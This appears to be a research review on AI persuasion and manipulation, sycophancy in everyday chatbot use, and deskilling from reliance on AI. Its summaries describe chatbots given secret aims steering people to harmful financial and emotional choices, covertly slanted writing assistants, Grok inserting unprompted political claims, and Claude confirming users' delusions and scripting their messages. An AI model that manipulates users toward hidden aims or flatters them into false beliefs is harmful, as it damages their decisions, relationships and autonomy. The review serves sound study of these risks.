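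In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

It isn't obvious whether any of this counts as manipulation. The AI made its case openly and gave reasons, but the people it talked to seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether they felt the AI had lied. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why more claims persuade better, which the data can't distinguish between. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to contain an argument that suits the listener, or people may take the length of the list as a sign that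 the case is strong. The first two are fairly close to ordinary persuasion, at least when the claims are true, but the third would exploit a weakness in judgement.

### Personalisation and emotional appeals

Much of the public worry has been about AI that tailors its message to each person. The 2025 experiments tested this by giving models each participant's starting opinion and reasons, sometimes with nine facts such as age and party, and by training models on such data. On average, tailoring added 0.43 points to the effect, and no method added more than one point. This is good evidence that simple tailoring does little in a single political conversation, but weaker evidence about an assistant that can draw on months of a person's messages and what they reveal about her fears.

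Psychological techniques did no better. Two strategies did worse than a simple instruction to be persuasive: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences through sympathetic conversation. The 2026 experiments had similar results for human persuaders. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, values or open questions than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

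These results mostly concern opinions about public policy, where it is natural to ask for facts. Emotional appeals might have more effect on decisions about a friendship or a job, where a person also has to weigh her feelings.

### Hidden aims

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) came closer to studying manipulation in the strict sense. They gave chatbots a secret aim and designed each choice so that one option was clearly best.

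The researchers assigned 233 people to make either financial or emotional decisions. In one financial scenario, a user wanted a fitness tracker within a budget. One option met the need. The others were a product that probably didn't exist, one that cost too much, and one whose subscription fees would eventually exceed the budget. In the emotional scenarios, which included a conflict with a close friend, the best option was to tackle the problem, and the others were to withdraw, vent or blame oneself.

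Participants rated the options, talked with a chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated them again. Every chatbot ran on GPT-4o and had access to the participant's personality scores. The neutral one was instructed to help, and the manipulative ones to steer the person towards a particular harmful option, with 100 points for success, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the best one. One of the manipulative chatbots also had a list of manipulation tactics from psychology. The table shows the share of decisions that changed in each direction.

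| Change after the conversation | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives different figures for financial harm, 35.8% with the neutral chatbot and 62.3% with the one that had a hidden aim. The gap between the two chatbots is large in both sets of figures. The list of tactics did not detectably change how often people switched, perhaps because GPT-4o had already learned such tactics in training.

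Most people found the manipulative chatbots helpful. In the financial scenarios, 13% of people whose chatbot had only a hidden aim mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 29% of those whose chatbot also had manipulation tactics. In the emotional scenarios, fewer than 10% of either group did.

This is strong evidence that a chatbot with a hidden aim can lead people to a worse choice. The rates probably wouldn't be the same in real life. Each group had fewer than 40 people. They were also choosing among unbranded products for an imaginary user, with none of their own money at stake, so they may have been easier to persuade than they would be in a shop. But Sabour and colleagues excluded people with mental or physical health conditions, some of whom might be easier to manipulate.

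An operator can also corrupt the evidence a chatbot draws on. *The Illusion of Choice* describes an experiment on systems that retrieve documents and answer from them. The researchers planted bad sources and instructed the system to reframe what it found. In an artificial task with known right answers, people's accuracy fell by up to 50 percentage points.

Sycophancy can do similar harm without any hidden aim.

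### Suggestions that arrive while a person writes

AI can also change opinions without arguing. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant, based on the older model GPT-3, that offered to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to favour one side.

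People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, and their opinions also shifted, so the effect was probably not just due to the convenience of accepting a word with one keystroke. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The shifts in opinion were small, about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction, but the task took only about six minutes.

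Few people noticed the slant. The assistant's suggestions seemed unbalanced to 10% of people whose view it shared and 30% of those whose view it opposed. The influence was therefore hidden, which Susser and colleagues require for manipulation. However, nobody had targeted the writers' particular weaknesses, and Jakesch and colleagues point out that a model could have such a slant by accident. People might then lose some authenticity without anyone trying to manipulate them.

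A follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, describes two more experiments with 2,582 people. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, on which many people already hold firm views. Opinions still moved almost half a point towards the assistant's side on a five-point scale, even among people who accepted none of its suggestions. A disclaimer like the ones on commercial chatbots did not protect people from this shift.

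If people are influenced by text they rejected, the effect must come from reading it. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. The AI assistant's suggestions appeared when writers paused, often before they had worked out what they thought. The writers then stopped looking for their own ideas and started judging the assistant's, building on those they agreed with. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text. They were right in the sense that they chose every sentence, but the assistant strongly influenced the options they chose from.

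All these assistants were deliberately one-sided. In the 2023 experiment, 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported its assigned view. An ordinary writing tool with a milder slant would probably have a smaller effect on each text, but people would use it for many more texts.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In most of these experiments, the researchers made sure that participants were exposed to the influence. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when exposure isn't guaranteed. They built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight more weeks.

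One group kept the ordinary chatbot. For another, the researchers secretly told the chatbot to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only where the subject fitted naturally and at most once per conversation. The last group used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

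The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. Velez and colleagues also treated one survey question, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as if it were a referendum. On that measure, covert argument moved 1% of votes and the open conversation 21%. The 1% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points, so the true effect could be zero or could exceed three points.

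Lack of exposure is part of the explanation. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the argument, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story and suggested economic topics to the platform, and by the end 60% had encountered it. Even so, the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of this group's conversations.

But exposure explains only part of the difference. When Velez and colleagues adjusted for the people who never received the argument, the covert effect rose only to 0.068, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert conversations also contained less text about basic income, with a median of 54 words each, compared with 212 in the open one. Timing probably contributed as well, because people answered the survey straight after the open conversation but possibly weeks after the last covert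 mention.

The comparison between 1 and 21 points therefore mixes the effect of secrecy with those of length, frequency and timing. It does not show that hidden influence is weak in itself, and another test on the same platform suggests that it is not. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had secretly told to be positive with some and balanced with others. The two groups' opinions then differed by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight-week campaign. A hidden slant seems to work reasonably well once people are already discussing the subject, but a covert persuader has difficulty getting them to discuss it without revealing the attempt to persuade.

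Even with the restrained version, people in the covert group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and slightly less willing to recommend it. Velez and colleagues argue that a company trying this would lose customers, and that a stronger version would be easier to detect. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The covert group trusted the chatbot about as much as the others did and used it about as often, although they were being paid to use it.

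The experiment could overstate or understate the effect of covert persuasion. It used an issue on which many people have no firm opinion and paid participants for at least ten conversations a week, both of which should have made persuasion easier. But the chatbot had no special training in persuasion, and participants knew they were in a study. In the 2025 experiments, persuasion training raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, so a determined operator might have a larger effect than the eight-week campaign did.

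Laboratory experiments measure what happens once a persuasive conversation has started. To estimate the effect on a population, we also need to know how often such conversations happen. Persuasive conversations about politics seem to be rare, which limits their effect, but people have much less of this protection in personal matters. Someone who asks a chatbot which loan to take, or whether to leave her job, has raised the subject herself and wants a long answer. Sabour's experiment is closer to this situation, which Velez and colleagues did not test.

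### Everyday use and how long effects last

Velez and colleagues report, from Anthropic's figures, that about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote, and nearly 6% concerned politics, public policy or social issues. People who discuss politics with a chatbot are probably more politically engaged than average, and their opinions are usually harder to change.

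At least one widely used chatbot has clearly pushed a political claim unprompted. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. People noticed quickly, which fits the view that crude attempts are easy to spot. This is little reassurance about subtle attempts, since we would expect to hear mainly about the ones that were discovered. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. None of this shows how many people have changed their minds as a result.

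Small effects could still matter in a close election. Mor Naaman, who worked on both co-writing experiments, told Science News that swaying only 20,000 people in Pennsylvania might be enough to swing an election. One slanted model would have to reach a great many undecided voters to do that, and rival campaigns would presumably be using AI too.

Most of the measured effects fade gradually. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the social media test on Velez's platform, about 60% remained after three weeks. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months after their conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was no clear sign that the effect of covert argument built up over the eight weeks. Sabour and colleagues and Jakesch and colleagues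 measured opinions only on the day of the experiment, so we don't know how long those changes lasted.

How much the fading matters depends on what people do in the meantime. An opinion about basic income that drifts back within months may have had no consequences. But to affect a vote, a loan or a resignation, a new opinion only has to last until the person acts. In the charity experiment, AI's influence on new decisions to donate was no longer detectable about four and a half months later, but people had already given the money.

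## Distorted judgement in everyday chatbot use

In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers told a chatbot which side to take. But a chatbot can also harm people's judgement when nobody is trying to influence them, by agreeing with them too readily. This sycophancy probably comes largely from developers training chatbots to give answers that people like.

### How training for approval produces flattery

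A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. This makes it fluent, but it often handles conversations badly, so developers train it further. *Ask ChatGPT* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025) describes a key method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers and pick the ones they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the preference model, to predict what people will pick. They then train the chatbot to write answers that the preference model scores highly.

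In the usual version, the preference model gives each answer a score, r, and the scores predict people's choices like this:

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have the same score, people are equally likely to choose either. A lead of one point raises the chance that they choose the higher-scoring answer to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training then increases the average score of the chatbot's answers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

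The formula has no term for whether an answer is true, or whether the person would still be glad of it a year later. A chatbot could tell the woman who has quarrelled with her manager that the manager is persecuting her, or it could ask her what happened before the quarrel. If 60% of people who compare the two answers on the spot prefer the first, the preference model will score it about 0.4 points higher. A year later, after some of them have resigned over such quarrels, perhaps 80% would prefer the second, but nobody asks them, so their later view does not affect the training.

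Even a modest preference for flattery among the people comparing answers can change a chatbot a lot, because training favours whichever answer scores higher. If the penalty for drifting from the original model is weak, a 60–40 split in favour of flattering answers could produce a chatbot that flatters its users nearly every time.

Wang and Kantarcioglu cite evidence that both people and preference models sometimes choose sycophantic answers over truthful ones. They also report that chatbots often admit to mistakes they haven't made when a user challenges them. Sharma and colleagues note that developers now supplement human feedback with artificial training data, often based on written principles for how the model should behave, but that human feedback still plays a central part.

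### One week of conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues tried to measure how often ordinary chatbot use puts people's judgement at risk. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. To protect privacy, they used AI models to classify the conversations and looked only at the resulting statistics and summaries.

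They were looking for situational disempowerment in people's beliefs, value judgements and actions. A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so they mainly measured the *potential* for each kind of distortion:

- **Reality distortion potential:** the chatbot could give the user false beliefs, for instance by assuring the woman that her manager is plotting against her.
- **Value judgement distortion potential:** the user hands moral questions to the chatbot. The woman might ask whether she is a bad colleague and accept the verdict.
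- **Action distortion potential:** the user hands over decisions or actions that involve her values. She might ask for a resignation letter and send it unchanged.

They rated each kind as none, mild, moderate or severe. For reality distortion, "mild" includes letting a small factual error pass, "moderate" includes endorsing a questionable belief, and "severe" means confirming a delusion or making information up. For the other two, the rating depends mostly on how much the user delegates. Occasionally asking for an opinion is "mild", and handing over decisions in many parts of life is "severe".

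They also rated four "amplifying factors", which are not disempowering in themselves but might make disempowerment more likely. These are treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it for daily functioning, and vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis or a recent bereavement. Potential distortion and signs that distortion had occurred were both generally more common where these factors were stronger.

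A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233. The table combines the study's results with approximate rates from a summary by Anthropic.

| Kind of distortion | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it had occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) | 1 in 2,100 (0.048%) |
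| Value judgement | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Action | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 (0.018%) |

The averages combine topics with very different rates. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, although a chart in Anthropic's summary shows a figure closer to 9.5%. The rate was about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which accounted for around 40% of all conversations. A chatbot that people use less for programming and more for personal problems could therefore have a much higher average, even if it behaved exactly like Claude.

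If people have 100 million conversations a day with chatbots, and 0.076% of them have severe potential for reality distortion, that is 76,000 conversations a day (100,000,000 × 0.00076). Sharma and colleagues chose 100 million as a conservative assumption, since ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. The number of people affected could be lower, because one person in a long crisis could account for dozens of these conversations. The estimate assumes that people have the same kinds of conversations with other chatbots as they do with Claude.

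### What happened in the conversations

When Claude risked distorting a user's view of reality, it was usually by agreeing with the user and rarely by making things up. In one group of severe cases, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were following them. Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED" and treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. The users then proposed larger theories, and Claude endorsed those too. More often, these conversations were about what someone else was thinking or feeling, which Claude had no way to know.

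Value judgement distortion mostly involved Claude passing judgement on people. Users asked whether they were in the wrong, and Claude called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" without asking what the users wanted from a relationship. Action distortion most often involved Claude writing complete scripts for users. Some users asked what to say to a romantic interest, sent Claude's words, and came back for the next message.

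Some of these people later regretted it, writing that the message "wasn't me" or that they should have listened to their own intuition. Those who had come to believe something false mostly showed no regret, even though some had ended relationships or lost money.

Users generally asked for what they got, and Claude had no hidden aim, so none of this fits the usual definition of manipulation. Anthropic describes the users as voluntarily ceding their judgement to a chatbot that went along with it, so it thinks reducing sycophancy is necessary but won't be enough.

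### Approval ratings and the rise through 2025

Sharma and colleagues applied the same classification to more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs up more often than average. This is what we would expect if users can approve of a conversation at the time but not endorse it later.

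Ratings fell below average where users showed signs of having acted against their own values. This is unsurprising, since the researchers often identified these cases by the user's expressions of regret. It is more telling that people who had apparently adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations above average, because user feedback can't correct errors that users haven't noticed.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 shortly before, but the increase took several months, and a change of model alone would probably have caused a sudden jump. People were also discussing more personal subjects, but this can't fully explain the increase because the rate rose within those subjects too.

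The rise may partly reflect who leaves feedback. As models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people click the thumbs down over broken code, so personal conversations make up a larger share of the feedback. Users may also have become more willing to tell a chatbot about their troubles. Anthropic says sycophancy has declined with each generation of its models, which makes it harder to blame the models alone. Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause, and the trend is weak evidence that chatbots are becoming more harmful.

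### How reliable the numbers are

To check the classifier, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds because, on a four-level scale, a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

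A test of 50 conversations is also too small to establish the accuracy of such low rates. The 0.076% figure corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, roughly 1% of those that Opus 4.5 rated. If the model had wrongly marked 1% of them as severe, errors could account for nearly the entire figure, and the test can't rule that out. The summaries describe many cases that seem clearly worrying, so it is unlikely that most of the flags were mistakes. But the rates are best treated as rough estimates, and Sharma and colleagues warn against reading them as precise.

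Other errors would make the reported rates too low. In a separate test, the first filter removed about 12% of the conversations that the full classifier would have rated moderate or severe. The researchers could see only one conversation at a time, so they would miss someone who followed bad advice and never mentioned it again. They say their figures for distortion that actually occurred are likely a lower bound, but they checked that part of the classifier on only a handful of examples.

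Claude was also grading Claude, and a model that has learned to treat warm agreement as helpful might not detect when another model from the same company agrees too much. The human ratings offer some protection, but one person's view of what counts as a "questionable belief" is open to dispute. Anthropic was also studying its own customers, though it is mildly reassuring that the results are not especially good publicity for the company. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis without access to the conversations. In a separate post about independent research, Anthropic says it has let three outside institutions design and run their own studies of Claude usage through the same privacy-preserving tool.

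The most important limitation is that a chatbot conversation can have the potential to cause harm without causing any. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a visit to the doctor, who knows more than the patient and controls the prescriptions. The doctor could therefore override what the patient wants, but most patients are better off for going.

### When people want to defer

A serious objection is that it may be paternalistic to call it disempowerment when users ask Claude for a verdict and like what they get. People have always asked others to decide things for them, and choosing to do so can be an exercise of autonomy. Someone who lets a trusted friend pick the restaurant, for example, has not lost control of her evening.

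One of the study's examples supports the objection. In an artificial conversation, a user has a report due at five, hasn't eaten by one o'clock, and asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". One answer tells the user to stop, eat something and then work for 45 minutes. Another gives much the same advice but adds that the user knows their own situation best, and asks what sounds more doable. The researchers' grading system, also based on Claude, classed the first answer as supporting disempowerment. Anthropic's preference model scored the first answer at 0.838 and the second at −0.139. If those scores follow the formula above, about 73% of people would prefer the first answer. They would arguably be right, since the user had sensibly chosen to let the chatbot make the decisions for an hour.

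Sharma and colleagues accept that their results might reflect a robust human wish to defer. They consider deference harmful only when it leads to false beliefs, or to judgements or actions that don't fit the person's values. But their scales for value judgements and actions largely measure how much a person delegates, so the scales will count some harmless delegation.

The objection is much weaker for false beliefs. Someone who asks a chatbot whether her neighbours are spying on her presumably wants to know the truth, and she hasn't agreed to be told "yes" whether or not it's true. The objection is also weaker when deference becomes a habit the user didn't choose. The reality distortion figures are therefore the study's best evidence of harm to autonomy, and the action figures are the most open to dispute.

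### Experiments on personal conflicts

We need experiments to learn what the people in Sharma's study would have believed or done without Claude. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first compared 11 leading models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. Reddit's majority is not an authority on ethics, but the gap between its judgements and the models' is large.

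They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a past conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot was set up to either endorse or disapprove of their behaviour. People with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than the others did, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. In another experiment, which used imaginary conflicts, telling people that the advice came from an AI rather than a person did not reduce its influence.

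This is good evidence that what a chatbot says about a quarrel affects how people see it, at least straight afterwards. It is weaker evidence that flattery is to blame, because the study compared the flattering chatbot with one that disapproved of the people using it. Perhaps the critical chatbot made people more apologetic and the flattering one had little effect. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that people often took "neutral" answers as agreement.

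Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, which presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In one of their experiments, 1,099 people discussed a conflict. Those with the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more than those with the neutral one, and were no less able or willing to see the other side. In a separate three-week trial, people with the sycophantic chatbot were no more certain of their views than those with the neutral one, but were more certain than those whose chatbot challenged them.

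The two sets of results are compatible, because a chatbot that pushes back can make people reconsider even if one that agrees leaves their views roughly where a neutral one would. If this explanation is right, much of the harm from sycophancy is that people miss criticism that a good friend might have offered. This matters for someone who went to the chatbot instead of a friend, but it is less alarming than flattery steadily driving ordinary people towards more extreme views.

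### Sycophantic advice compared with no advice

The strongest evidence against that idea comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave about 1,500 American adults ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included how much of $3 to give to a stranger, how to divide money between savings and a fund, and how much tax somebody owed. People first said which way they were leaning. Then they either decided straight away, talked to an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, or talked to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

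The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the way the person was already leaning. Yet it brought the decisions of people leaning in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no chat. If people had taken what it said at face value, their decisions should have ended up further apart, as 82% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted. The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less, but did not push them apart.

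Conlon and Schwardmann think that people discount the flattery. Someone who knows that a chatbot always praises its users can ignore the praise and still learn from the facts and counterarguments. On questions with a correct answer, people became somewhat more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations. People who used AI at least weekly also converged more than less frequent users, which would make sense if experience teaches them to discount the praise.

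The result is limited as evidence about autonomy. Many of the decisions had no correct answer, so if a chatbot draws everyone towards the same view of how much to give a stranger, some of them may be moving away from their own values. The decisions were also small and unemotional, and spending three minutes on a savings problem is very different from exchanging a hundred messages about a marriage. In Sharma's data, the risk was concentrated in personal matters and among people in distress, and this experiment barely covers either.

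Some evidence also points in the other direction for problems that require people to test their own ideas. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the experiment suggests that AI can strengthen people's tendency to look for evidence that fits what they already believe.

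### Whether users reward flattery

If people always preferred more flattery, companies that train chatbots on user approval would keep adding it, but experimental results on this preference seem to conflict. When Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best. But Conlon and Schwardmann found that people considered a more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

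*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) reports two studies of a model given four different sets of instructions. About 400 people each used one version, either to discuss policy questions or to improve an email. When a simulated user kept pressing it to accept a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the model with no special instructions and 9% for the most sycophantic version. Yet people found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary model.

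Each study had only about 50 people per version, so a small preference for extra flattery could have gone undetected. The versions also did not differ detectably in how often people changed their minds, but samples this small could have missed a difference there too.

Still, all three papers fit a simple explanation. People seem to like roughly the amount of agreement that ordinary chatbots already provide. They rate a chatbot lower if it agrees noticeably less, but no higher if it agrees more. The neutral chatbot in Ibrahim's experiment was probably less agreeable than a commercial one, so it lost the comparison.

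Sharma and colleagues found something similar when they tested Anthropic's preference model directly. They wrote 360 artificial prompts to elicit answers that would distort someone's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and kept the one the preference model scored highest. Selecting answers this way barely changed the rate of disempowering ones. On this evidence, training on approval gives companies little reason to make chatbots more sycophantic, but a reason not to make them much less so. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, and found no trend towards greater sycophancy over time.

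## Reliance on AI and the loss of skill

Sycophancy makes advice worse, but people can also lose some of their skill when they rely on a system that gives good, honest advice, because they stop checking its answers or stop practising what it does for them.

A hospital might give its doctors software that marks suspicious spots on scans. On the first day, a doctor might accept a wrong mark because the software made it, which is automation bias. After a year, she might be worse at finding tumours without the software, which is deskilling, the loss of a skill through disuse. A trainee who has always had the software might never learn to find tumours herself. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and human skills, calls this failure to learn "never-skilling".

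Being misled by AI, losing a skill and failing to learn one are different problems, though people often treat them as one. Evidence for one isn't evidence for the others. A doctor can be misled by an AI's wrong mark without having lost any skill. Deskilling is also easier to detect than a failure to learn, because the doctor's earlier results show what she could do before.

### How relying on AI affects skill

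Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, note that cognitive offloading, or handing mental work to a tool, can free people to focus on something more important and even improve their memory for new material. Whether it harms a skill depends on which part of the work people hand over. A student who asks how to start a fractions problem still has to solve it, but one who asks for the answer gets almost no practice.

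Practice matters because people learn largely by recalling what they know, noticing their mistakes and correcting them. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, explains that learning often lasts longer when conditions make practice feel harder. Psychologists call such conditions "desirable difficulties". An assistant that removes them can also prevent the learning, and a fluent explanation can make people feel they understand a method they have never used.

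Automation bias mostly comes from people saving themselves the effort of checking. If software is right 95 times out of 100, checking its output is tedious and usually finds nothing, so a busy person will tend to check less. Each decision to trust the software may be reasonable. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes deskilling as the accumulated result of many such decisions, each of which takes away a little practice.

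### Accepting wrong suggestions

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied automation bias in an experiment with 2,784 people. Each person looked at ten tables from company reports and judged whether the greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly taken from each table was right. Beck and colleagues had prepared the figures by hand to control the errors. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

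People judged about two thirds of these figures correctly. Accepting every figure would have given three out of seven, or 43%, so most people clearly did some checking. They caught 82% of simple slips, such as two confused digits, but only 31% of errors that required applying the definitions on the screen. One table had a correct figure, but people needed to know the rules well to see why, and only 21% judged it correctly. These last two results look more like poor understanding than excessive trust, because people rejected a correct figure as well as accepting wrong ones.

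Half the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures than the others, as we would expect if people avoid extra work. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their accuracy was no worse, at 68% compared with 66% for the rest. This difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference.

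People who viewed AI favourably accepted more errors. This is only a correlation, and fewer than half of the participants answered the attitude survey. The experiment also had no group working without AI suggestions, so it doesn't show how many mistakes people would have made on their own.

Doctors can also rely on AI too much. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies in which doctors' accuracy fell sharply when the AI was wrong, and a trial in which wrong advice misled even doctors with training in AI. But doctors can rely on AI too little as well. In another trial, GPT-4 alone scored 92% on written diagnostic cases, while doctors with access to it scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%. Telling people to trust AI less would therefore not solve the problem, because they also need to know when to trust it.

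### Deskilling in colonoscopy

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. A standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors in Poland who had begun to use AI that highlights possible growths. According to Sánchez, their detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% before they started using it to 22.4% after months of routine use, a drop of about a fifth.

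The study compared the same service before and after it introduced AI, without random assignment. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) warns that such a comparison can't separate lost skill from general trends or from changes in doctors' effort or the mix of patients. For example, if doctors tended to use the AI on patients more likely to have growths, the detection rate among the remaining patients would fall even if nobody had lost skill. A better test would give the tool to different teams in a random order and keep measuring how well they work without it.

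A later Norwegian trial found no deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it, and counted the examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
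|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some of their examinations when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss might therefore be temporary. One possible cause is that doctors move their eyes less when they expect software to point things out, and this habit might disappear once they stop using it.

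The Norwegian result isn't strong evidence that doctors are safe from deskilling. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall in detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the Polish one. Their detection rate did not improve with AI, and some of them may have largely ignored it, leaving them little chance to become dependent on it. The less experienced doctors were gaining experience over roughly two years, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

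### Better results with more reliance

Even if doctors lose some skill, their patients may be better off. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. If doctors always have working AI, their patients might gain more from it than they lose from the doctors' weaker unaided skill.

The strongest evidence that reliance on AI can coincide with better care comes from breast screening in Sweden. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results of a randomised trial with about 106,000 women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Normally two radiologists read every scan. Lund University explains that in the AI group, software marked suspicious findings for the radiologists and gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one or two of them would read it.

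Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the group without AI. Doctors diagnosed the rest before the next screening. Per 1,000 women, screening found 6.4 cancers with AI and 5.0 without. The rate of false alarms among healthy women was the same in both groups, and radiologists had 44% fewer readings with AI. Between screenings, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, though this difference could be due to chance.

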